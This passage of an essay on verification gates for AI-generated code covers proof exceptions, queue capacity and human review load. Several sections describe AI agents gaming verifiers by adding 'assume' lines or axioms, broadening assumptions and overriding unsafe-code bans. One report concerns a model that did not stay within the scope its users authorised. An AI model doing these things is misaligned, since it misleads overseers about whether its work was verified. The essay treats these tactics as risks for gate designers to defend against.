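GNATprove assumes that this division is safe and checks everything else as usual. The author has to give a reason and label the message either a false positive or "intentional". "Intentional" means that the check can fail but the author doesn't consider that a bug. The label has no effect on the analysis, so auditors should read the exceptions labeled intentional first. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* says that GNATprove warns about any justification that no longer matches a message, which helps a team remove old exceptions.

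SPARK also has `pragma Assume`, which is more powerful because one assumed fact can support many later proofs. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* recommends it for facts about the outside environment and notes that it can also serve as a run-time check.

Rust uses a compiler instead of a prover. The compiler prevents most memory errors by controlling which parts of a program can change each piece of memory. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, the programmer can also do a few things the compiler can't check, such as reading an array without a bounds test:

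```rust
fn read_at(a: &[i32; 8], i: usize) -> i32 {
    assert!(i < 8);
    // SAFETY: the line above keeps i below 8
    unsafe { *a.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* points out that the compiler still applies its normal rules to ordinary code inside an `unsafe` block. It assumes only that the programmer has made the block's extra operations safe. An auditor can find each block by searching for the keyword `unsafe`.

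Some of these blocks correct a false rejection. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues) gives the example of a function that splits a list in two and lets the caller change both halves. This is safe because the halves don't overlap, but the compiler treats them as the same memory and rejects the program. Rust's standard library therefore contains a version with an unsafe block. Its maintainers reviewed this one exception, and other programmers can call the function from ordinary checked code.

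### How far one exception reaches

An auditor who reads only the line marked with an exception can miss much of the exception's effect. After GNATprove processes a check, it assumes that the check succeeded. The same logic lets an analyser report twelve related alarms as one. If someone wrongly justifies the first of twelve reads at position *i*, GNATprove can report the other eleven as proved.

Rust has a similar problem. If an unsafe block relies on a stored length of 8 and an ordinary function elsewhere changes the length to 9, the block becomes wrong even though nobody has edited it. Astrauskas and colleagues note that a reviewer has to read all the code that could change the data the block relies on.

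Contradictory assumptions do the most damage. Lean's documentation shows that an author who assumes a false statement can prove that 2 = 5. Assumptions that are each reasonable can also contradict each other. If one engineer assumes that the sensor always delivers eight readings and another assumes that it never delivers more than six, the verifier can prove anything about code that relies on both assumptions, including that the code never reads outside the array.

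GNATprove can optionally warn about assumptions that are always false and about unreachable code, which is often a sign of a contradiction. AdaCore says these checks take about a second per property. That short delay is worth accepting in a gate that allows assumptions, though the prover won't find every contradiction.

### Deviations and break-glass access

Organisations also grant exceptions through paperwork. MISRA C, a set of programming rules that began in the car industry, classes each rule as mandatory, required or advisory. A developer can never break a mandatory rule, but can break a required one with a formal deviation record. MISRA's compliance guidance doesn't accept a developer's convenience alone as a reason for a deviation.

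"Break-glass" access is for emergencies. A doctor might need the record of an unconscious patient on another ward, and waiting for an administrator could be fatal. The system grants access immediately and logs it so that it can be reviewed later.

| | MISRA deviation | Typical break-glass access |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A technical case, with the risks and any precautions | The emergency, in free text or from a list |
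| Approver | A designated authority, before release | Nobody beforehand, a reviewer afterwards |
| Scope | A named rule in a named place or type of use | One patient's record or one privileged account |
| Expiry | Usually none, so it lasts as long as the code | Often minutes or hours |

A gate for AI outputs could use both forms. An unproved claim in code that will run for years calls for something like a deviation with an expiry date. Break-glass access suits an operator who has to shut down a failing heater while the verifier is offline. Because it relies on later review, it is a poor choice for irreversible actions, unless waiting would do more harm.

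### When the exception becomes routine

Reviewing exceptions afterward works only if there are few enough to read. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's patient record system, which let staff exceed their normal permissions if they gave a reason. Staff used this mechanism too often and too widely for it to be an exception. The log was huge and many of the reasons were preset or uninformative, so auditors had no practical way to search it for misuse.

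Much of the problem was that the normal permissions didn't match how the hospital worked, so the staff weren't necessarily doing anything wrong. Røstad and Edsberg found that the more informative reasons could help designers work out which permissions to change. The exception hid the rules' high false rejection rate.

Rust's record is better. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found that 29% of crates (Rust packages) used the `unsafe` keyword, and more than 90% had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. Over ten months, the number of unsafe blocks stayed the same in more than 80% of the most downloaded crates, and the rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases. Astrauskas and colleagues found unsafe code in 23.6% of crates in a collection 16 months newer. In January 2023 the figure was 21,506 of 103,516, or about 21%, according to *Is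 unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023). Differences in method may explain part of the decline, but there is no sign that unsafe code is becoming the norm.

The blocks are also small. Astrauskas and colleagues counted the simple instructions the compiler generates for each block and found that three quarters of the blocks had 21 or fewer. For comparison, a block that only calls an empty function twice has 12.

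Counting uses of the `unsafe` keyword understates how much code depends on unsafe code. Evans and colleagues traced calls between crates and found that 46% to 55% of crates, depending on how they treated ambiguous calls, contained functions that might run unsafe code. They assumed the standard library was safe and excluded it. For an auditor, a more useful figure from the study is that 38% of crates with no unsafe code of their own depended on a crate that had some. A developer who searched only their own project would not find that unsafe code.

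Evans and colleagues asked 20 Rust developers why they used `unsafe`, the language's escape hatch, and 55% chose better performance while 10% said they needed it to make their code compile. Most (65%) said they checked such code by reading it very carefully. Twenty volunteers from an online forum are a weak sample, but careful reading has failed in practice. Actix, a popular web framework, had more than 100 unsound uses of `unsafe` that the community discovered only after a worried user wrote about them. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (2024) likewise argues that keeping unsafe code small, documented and behind a safe interface isn't enough to deliver the safety Rust promises.

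Both exceptions are easy to use, since a Rust programmer only has to type a word and a nurse only has to give a reason. Their rates of use probably differ because most application code is easy to write in safe Rust, whereas hospital staff often had no other way to open a record they needed. An operator can therefore keep exceptions rare by making the normal route work, and a gate with many false rejections will get many exceptions whatever its policy.

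### When the generator writes its own exceptions

An AI agent told to make a program pass verification can add a one-line `assume`. The verifier treats this the same as an assumption by an engineer who has measured a sensor. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading proofs, and recommends stronger checks for them than for honest human work.

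The Lean community discussed this in May 2025, after questions about proofs from the AI company DeepSeek. One contributor to Lean Zulip (2025), the community's chat forum, thought DeepSeek hadn't run its final proof through a normal Lean build, which would have caught the problem. The contributor also said that Mathlib's reviewers would decline any submission that added an axiom, but that this process worked only until someone deliberately tried to fool them.

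Several tools now enforce the rule, including comparator, which checked the Fermat proof. SafeVerify, listed on Reservoir, compares a submission with a file of intended theorems and rejects the submission if a theorem uses any axiom beyond the three standard ones. Lean also lets a project record the axioms a theorem should depend on and fail the build if the list changes, so an update to someone else's library can't add an axiom unnoticed.

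These checks can have bugs. In another thread on Lean Zulip (2025), a contributor warned that the function SafeVerify was using to collect axioms could return an empty list for a proof that depended on `sorry`. Under a list of requirements in a third Lean Zulip (2025) thread, a checker could reject a few valid proofs it couldn't handle, but could not accept any invalid ones.

A total ban on new axioms would also block some useful proofs. Lean's `native_decide` checks a calculation by running compiled code, which can be much faster than doing it in the kernel, but the proof depends on the whole compiler. Older versions of Lean recorded this dependence with the same general axioms each time. From version 4.29, each use gets its own axiom containing the exact statement it proves, so an auditor can accept one calculation without accepting all the others.

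Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a gate whose operator can list theorems that may go unproved. The gate still checks each listed theorem's statement, but ignores errors and forbidden axioms in its proof. The operator can also permit a whole family of axioms with a wildcard, but Axiom Math advises against this for untrusted code because an attacker could give a malicious axiom a matching name. The broad allow-rules in Claude Code have the same weakness.

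For AI-written work, the safest default is to refuse any output that adds an assumption and send the request to a person. The gate has to compare the exact wording of the assumptions and everything that wording depends on, because an agent could replace a narrow assumption with a broad one without changing the total. It also has to detect every form an exception can take. In Dafny, for example, an author can avoid a proof without writing `assume`, either by marking a lemma as an axiom and omitting its body or by declaring that code outside Dafny implements a method.

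The agent that writes the code shouldn't control the ban on unsafe code. Evans and colleagues found a Rust library that turned on a compiler setting against unsafe code, then overrode it for individual functions. Rust also has a stricter setting, `forbid`, that later code can't override. An operator should apply it from outside the files the agent can edit.

### What an exception should cost

An exception has to take less time than bypassing the gate, or people will bypass it. But if it also takes less time than a proof, people will stop writing proofs. Suppose the fast, precise gate from the earlier cost model falsely rejects a program. The user needs 11 minutes to get it through, ten to rework it and one to resubmit it, while bypassing the gate takes 6.8. A five-minute exception stops the bypassing, but the user will request one even though ten minutes of rework would have produced a proof.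 To encourage both proofs and compliance, an exception would have to take more than 11 minutes and less than 6.8, which is impossible.

The operator can fix this by catching more bypasses. If the chance of losing an eight-hour day rises from 1% to 5%, a bypass takes 26 minutes on average: 2 for the bypass itself and 24 for the expected loss. A 15-minute exception is then quicker than a bypass but slower than a ten-minute rework, so users will rework programs that need ten minutes and request exceptions for those that need hours.

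Requiring a form for each exception isn't enough to keep out outputs that really do violate the specification. A user who would lose four hours to a correct rejection will happily spend 15 minutes on a form, so someone must be able to refuse the request. Forms also do little to deter AI agents. If 200 agents each request one exception a day and each review takes 15 minutes, people will spend 50 hours a day reviewing requests.

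### Workable limits

Someone other than the requester should approve each exception. If the requester is an AI agent, the approver should be a person rather than another copy of the agent. The approver needs to see the claim, the reason for believing it and the proofs that rely on it. In an emergency, approval can come afterwards, within a fixed time.

A cap on recorded exceptions limits how many unproven claims can be wrong at once. The risk of error grows with each claim, as it does with each retry. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a program with a hundred of them has a 63% chance of containing at least one false claim. When a project reaches its cap, the team has to prove an old claim before adding a new one, or get approval from someone more senior. The cap should cover the libraries a program uses as well as its own code, because otherwise developers can avoid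 it by moving their exceptions into a library.

An expiry date stops temporary exceptions from becoming permanent. A team that adds 20 exceptions a month would have 240 after a year, but only about 60 open at any time if each expires after 90 days and none are renewed. An expired exception should make the next check fail, and the team should be warned early enough to renew it or find a proof. Shutting down a running heater because an exception has expired could be more dangerous than the unproved claim. As with hazard ratings, an exception should end early if the facts change. For example, replacing the sensor should cancel every assumption about the old one.

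The operator should publish how many exceptions are open, how old they are and which rules they concern. If half of them concern the same rule, engineers should look for a false rejection they can fix. Publishing the count puts pressure on teams to merge five narrow assumptions into one broad one, so the operator should also report how many proofs depend on each exception.

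## Whether faster gates can keep up with growing AI output

A gate made ten times as fast will still fall behind if AI systems submit more than ten times as many outputs. Users notice the delay well before then, because outputs that arrive at random queue behind one another even when the gate has spare capacity.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a single checker can complete an average of μ checks an hour and outputs arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. In the standard model of such a queue, where checking times also vary at random, the mean time from submission to verdict is

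1 / (μ − λ) hours,

as long as λ is below μ. If μ is 100, the check itself takes 36 seconds on average and the rest is waiting.

| Arrivals per hour | Capacity in use | Mean time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 67% | 1.8 minutes |
| 80 | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 12 minutes |
| 99 | 99% | 60 minutes |

The user in the earlier cost model will accept a delay of up to 1.8 minutes. To stay within that limit, the operator has to leave a third of the checker's capacity idle, which may look wasteful to whoever pays for the machines. At 100 arrivals an hour, the queue no longer settles at a stable length.

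Suppose arrivals start at 80 an hour and double every year. If engineers make the checker *k* times as fast, it will be as busy as before after log₂ *k* years. That takes about 3.3 years with a tenfold speed-up, and only one year longer with a twentyfold speed-up.

After those 40 months, the mean time to a verdict is still 18 seconds, because the queue moves ten times as fast. It returns to three minutes about three and a half months later, and arrivals exceed capacity roughly ten days after that. An operator who watches only the waiting time will get very little warning, so it is better to watch the share of capacity in use.

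### Work that machines can absorb

Operators can add machines as well as speed up the gates. Proof search and proof checking for separate submissions can usually run on separate machines, so twice as many machines can handle about twice as many outputs. The total cost rises with output, but the cost per check doesn't have to. Length alone isn't much of an obstacle either, since Lean's checker approved the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day of its announcement, according to Hindustan Times.

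Some of the work still needs people to approve specifications, decide on exceptions and rate hazards. If a new task needs 50 minutes of proof search and ten minutes for a person to read the specification, a prover ten times as fast cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15. An instant prover cuts it to ten, so no improvement in proof search can make the whole process more than six times as fast.

Human review also limits how many outputs a gate can handle. If 1% of outputs need a 15-minute human decision, a reviewer who works eight hours a day can make 32 decisions, enough for 3,200 outputs. If output doubles every year, the operator needs twice as many reviewers every year, unless the share of outputs that need a decision halves. A reviewer who is busy all day will have a growing backlog, just as a fully loaded machine does.

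Reusing specifications is the most promising way to reduce this work. A person can approve the rule "never read outside the array" once, and the gate can apply it to a million functions. But a function that decides who gets a loan needs its own specification, which its owner may want to change every month.

### Output is outgrowing human review

Code review gives some idea of what happens when output grows faster than the number of reviewers, though it isn't a formal gate.

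*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into its codebase. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

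The average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, and the size of the typical pull request also grew. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful work, and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

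He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss security holes and gradual damage to the code, and the researchers say they can't rule out a decline in quality.

The company kept up with the growth mainly by letting work skip human review. This is closer to weakening the gate than to bypassing it, because the company itself changed what a pull request needed before merging. The data can't show whether the AI reviewers accepted code that people would have refused. The company measured success by counting merged pull requests, which captured the faster output but not the change in who was checking it.

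Total volume at this company doubled about every eight months over the period. At that rate, making a gate ten times faster would absorb only a little over two years of growth. Few organisations will see such growth for long, though. This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, and He et al. regard their estimates of the productivity gain as an upper bound.

Open-source projects for AI research show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, which made up 17% of the total by the end of the study.

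Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. The rate fell below 30% for a group the study calls "fleet operators", compared with about 50% for the same category in early 2024. Some developers leave no trace of their AI use, so the 80% figure probably includes some AI-written code.

The latest self-reported figures from AI companies also point to rapid growth. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, says that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Neither figure measures how much code the agents produce or how much of it people keep.

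Finding bugs with AI has created a similar backlog. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find and fix vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It said human capacity was the bottleneck. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, then examined Anthropic's public register and counted 5,276 distinct, validated vulnerabilities, of which 217, or about 4%, had a public fix.

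### Proofs for 123 libraries

Verification is growing quickly too. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about widely used software that was not written with verification in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

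OSS-Fuzz uses fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. A fuzz test could try every possible three-byte file, since there are only about 16.8 million, but it can't try every file of several megabytes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that covered every permitted input. Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs.

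The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report by РБК-Украина, the proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000.

The work also exposed bugs that had survived years of testing. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, conditions an ordinary fuzz test would be unlikely to try. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected software, so a failed proof led to a fix instead of just a rejection.

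Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to inputs under 64 megabytes. The guarantee also depends on models of Linux and the RISC-V processor design, and covers only single-threaded programs with all their library code built in. A proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't directly cover the same library compiled for an ordinary PC.

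*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains an advantage of verifying compiled code. Proofs about machine instructions don't require a precise model of the programming language or trust in the compiler, as proofs about source code do. One processor model also works for programs written in many languages. The processor and Linux models still have to be correct.

The project scaled well partly because its specification needed little human work. "Does not crash" means much the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser, and people had already written the fuzz tests that show where data enters the code. But a decompression library could return the wrong file every time and still meet this specification.

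In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a verified interpreter for the 47 basic RISC-V processor instructions within 30 minutes. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions. The agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq and generated 2,848 lines of C++ from them. The interpreter passed all 265 tests that a language model had written and didn't crash on any of 98.2 million fuzzing inputs.

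Nobody intervened after giving the agent the requirements, so it wrote both the formal specification and the proofs. The 30 minutes don't include time for a person to check that the specification describes a RISC-V processor correctly. The task also suits this kind of automation because the instruction set has a detailed public manual.

Verifying new ideas can take longer. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics in Succinct's VEIL paper took one to two times as long as writing the paper. The work exposed a real bug. A mistake in the trusted part of the formalisation had also weakened one theorem, although Claude had proved the stronger version internally. The team found most of these problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work, and recommends building one early.

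### The optimists' case

Leonardo de Moura created both the solver Z3 and Lean. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Microsoft used Z3 to find thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle because small edits to the code could break them. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic search with proofs that people build themselves. The presentation lists more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extensions, more than 9,000 GitHub projects that depend on Lean, and industrial users including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft.

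For a long time, such explicit proofs were laborious to write. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models remove this labour, and that writing proofs suits them unusually well because the checker catches any hallucinated step. If verification becomes much cheaper, developers can verify much more software. They also have more reason to, since a proof can replace human review of AI-written code. Kleppmann would then prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

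On this view, the gate can keep up with growing AI output because the models that write more code also write the proofs. If a better model writes twice as much code and halves the work of proving each function correct, the total work of proving stays the same.

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, is also hopeful. In Metz's *Cyber Defence*, he compares software verification with AI's recent proofs of famous mathematical conjectures and says the same methods can apply. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, but companies hope to cut that to hours or days.

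Several of the optimists have something to gain. Barrett is co-chief executive of &Truth, a start-up that competes with Axiom and Logical Intelligence to build verification systems. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Theorem's business is verification. De Moura's Lean Focused Research Organization is a non-profit, but its success depends on people using Lean. These interests don't make a checked proof less valid, but they are a reason to be careful with forecasts of how much software these methods will eventually cover.

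### The specification becomes the bottleneck

The main reply starts from the premise that proofs are getting easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and the model produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events).

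Tolmach and Klaus regard the bugs as real and the result as good news. But they argue that a run like this doesn't show that the code is correct, because each proof is about a model of the code and a specification that the AI chose. As proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

Suppose an agent verifies the heater controller and reports that the room never exceeds 25 degrees. If its model of the room leaves out the heat stored in the radiator, the proof can be valid while the real room reaches 27 degrees. A faster proof checker won't help find that mistake, because finding it takes someone who understands radiators.

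Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification and audits, so it benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts. Their argument still agrees with evidence from people who don't sell these services. Kleppmann also expects the challenge to move to defining the specification. Vempaty and colleagues found that most of the Dafny programs they examined had no postcondition, which shows that a successful verification can mean little when nobody checks what it proves.

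Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, thinks the growth in volume has weakened the safeguards of reputation and expert review. When researchers spent years verifying a compiler or an operating-system kernel, their reputations depended on the work, so readers could assume they hadn't proved something trivial. Other experts reviewed the work and built on it, and they still found bugs. Keles guesses, without measurements, that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. The number of reviewers clearly hasn't grown a thousandfold.

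Keles notes that anyone can confirm a bug by running the failing example in a bug report, but a proof is a claim about every input, and a single mistake in a definition can undermine it. He therefore wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they have trusted. A gate's operator could likewise attach the specification and assumptions to every acceptance.

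Some software may never have a complete specification. Keles contrasts a car's engine with its seat. A database, like an engine, has a fairly precise job, while a user interface, like a seat, depends on taste and what its users want. A gate could check that a button never deletes a file without confirmation, but not that the screen is easy to understand.

Theorem generates specifications automatically where existing code already defines the right behaviour. Its *lf-lean* describes rocq-dove, a system for translating Rocq programs into Lean. For each source program, rocq-dove derives a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, then grades the AI's translations and proofs against it. People don't have to write a new specification for each program, so the method can cover many codebases at once.

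Theorem argues that much new work in a large codebase also preserves the behaviour of existing features, and so could get its specification the same way. If a model rewrites the search for the highest temperature reading, the specification could require the new search to return the same position as the old one for every set of readings. This approach would help with refactoring, translation and optimisation. It would also preserve any bug in the old search, and it can't supply a specification for behaviour that no earlier program had.

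Cheaper proofs don't guarantee that anyone will use the verified code. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification remains rare: tools are missing, the cost is high, and people may not adopt the verified code. Language models reduce the cost and may help build the tools, such as a precise model of an old language like COBOL. They help less with adoption, since a company may keep an unverified program to avoid disrupting its business.

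### Pressure that remains when the gate is fast and right

Better engineering can reduce waits and false rejections, but not the loss from correctly rejecting outputs that somebody wants. In the earlier model, that loss made up 4.8 of the 17.8 minutes (27%) at the slow, imprecise gate and 4.8 of the 6.0 minutes (80%) at the fast, precise one. As a gate improves, a larger share of the remaining complaints is about the standard itself.

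Competition makes this worse because a company whose gate correctly refuses a feature may also lose customers if a rival releases a similar one. This puts pressure on the operator, who can change the specification for everyone, as well as on any developer who wants to bypass the gate once.

AI companies made two opposite decisions in 2026. People judged the evidence in both cases and no mechanical check determined the result, so neither decision involved a formal gate.

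In February, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A faster or more accurate safety test wouldn't have removed this competitive pressure, because rivals would still have continued development during a pause. The case shows that a developer can loosen even a voluntary written commitment under such pressure, but not whether a precise, mechanically enforced rule would have lasted longer.

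In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer can thus hold back a valuable product when a test finds a specific fault. But OpenAI made this decision itself and can reverse it. It had begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, weeks earlier, so waiting probably cost it less than it would a company with nothing else to sell.

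The two decisions also differ in that Anthropic changed a general rule about future models, while OpenAI responded to evidence about one model. A refusal may be easier to defend when engineers can point to what went wrong, though two cases are far too few to establish that. If it is, that would favour gates that return a concrete counterexample.

A formal gate would at least make it easier to see when someone loosens the rules, because they have to edit the specification and the edit leaves a record. It can't stop an owner determined to loosen them. An agreement among competitors would reduce the commercial reason to do so, but ARIA moved away from its original gatekeeper plan partly because it thought such an agreement had become less likely.

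The evidence that a faster gate reduces bypassing is indirect. The studies of office security found that people comply less when compliance takes more effort, and F-16 pilots left the ground-collision system on after engineers had made needless activations rare. Neither is a before-and-after measurement of a formal gate for AI outputs. The company that He and colleagues studied is a closer case, but its reviewers were people, and their load rose instead of falling.

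An operator with many teams could test the claim by giving a random half of them a faster verifier, leaving the specification unchanged, and counting how many outputs took effect without a check in each half. It should separately count requests to loosen the specification, because these could rise even if bypassing fell.

### When cheaper checking invites more output

Faster gates could also increase the volume they have to handle. Economists call this a rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which can cancel some or all of the saving. Kleppmann's prediction that people would verify much more software if verification were cheap is a hopeful version of the same idea.

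The size of the effect depends on how strongly users respond to cost. Suppose the number of outputs is proportional to *c*^(−ε), where *c* is the cost of getting one output through the gate and ε measures the strength of the response. The total cost of checking is then proportional to *c*^(1−ε). The table shows what happens when *c* falls to a tenth of its value and the share of outputs that need a human decision stays the same.

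| Response to cost (ε) | Outputs | Total cost of checking | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |

If the response is weak, the operator still spends less on checking. But people have more decisions to make in every row, because a cheaper proof doesn't make a specification faster to read. An operator who counts only the machine savings could approve an improvement that overwhelms the reviewers.

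More output also means more harm from any gap in the specification. If one accepted output in 1,000 exploits a gap, accepting 1,000 outputs a day leads to one bad result a day, and accepting 10,000 leads to ten.

Project Glasswing offers a partial parallel. AI made it much easier to find possible vulnerabilities, and Anthropic then introduced a scanner that lets software maintainers request their own reports. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he analysed, 19 described no vulnerability. Easier detection had moved much of the work to the maintainers who check the reports. These reports are alarms rather than outputs waiting at a gate, so we can't use them to estimate how large a rebound in verification would be.

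A rebound in the number of checks makes the world safer if developers are using the faster gate on programs they would otherwise have released unchecked. It is a problem if the faster gate leads generators to submit work that nobody needs, or many slight variations of the same rejected program.

An operator can limit the damage by capping submissions according to the human time available. In the earlier example, one reviewer can make enough decisions for 3,200 outputs a day. If the reviewer needs a third of the day free to keep the queue short, the cap should be about 2,100. The cap brings back some of the waiting that the faster verifier removed, so users will accept it more readily if it applies only to outputs that need a human decision.
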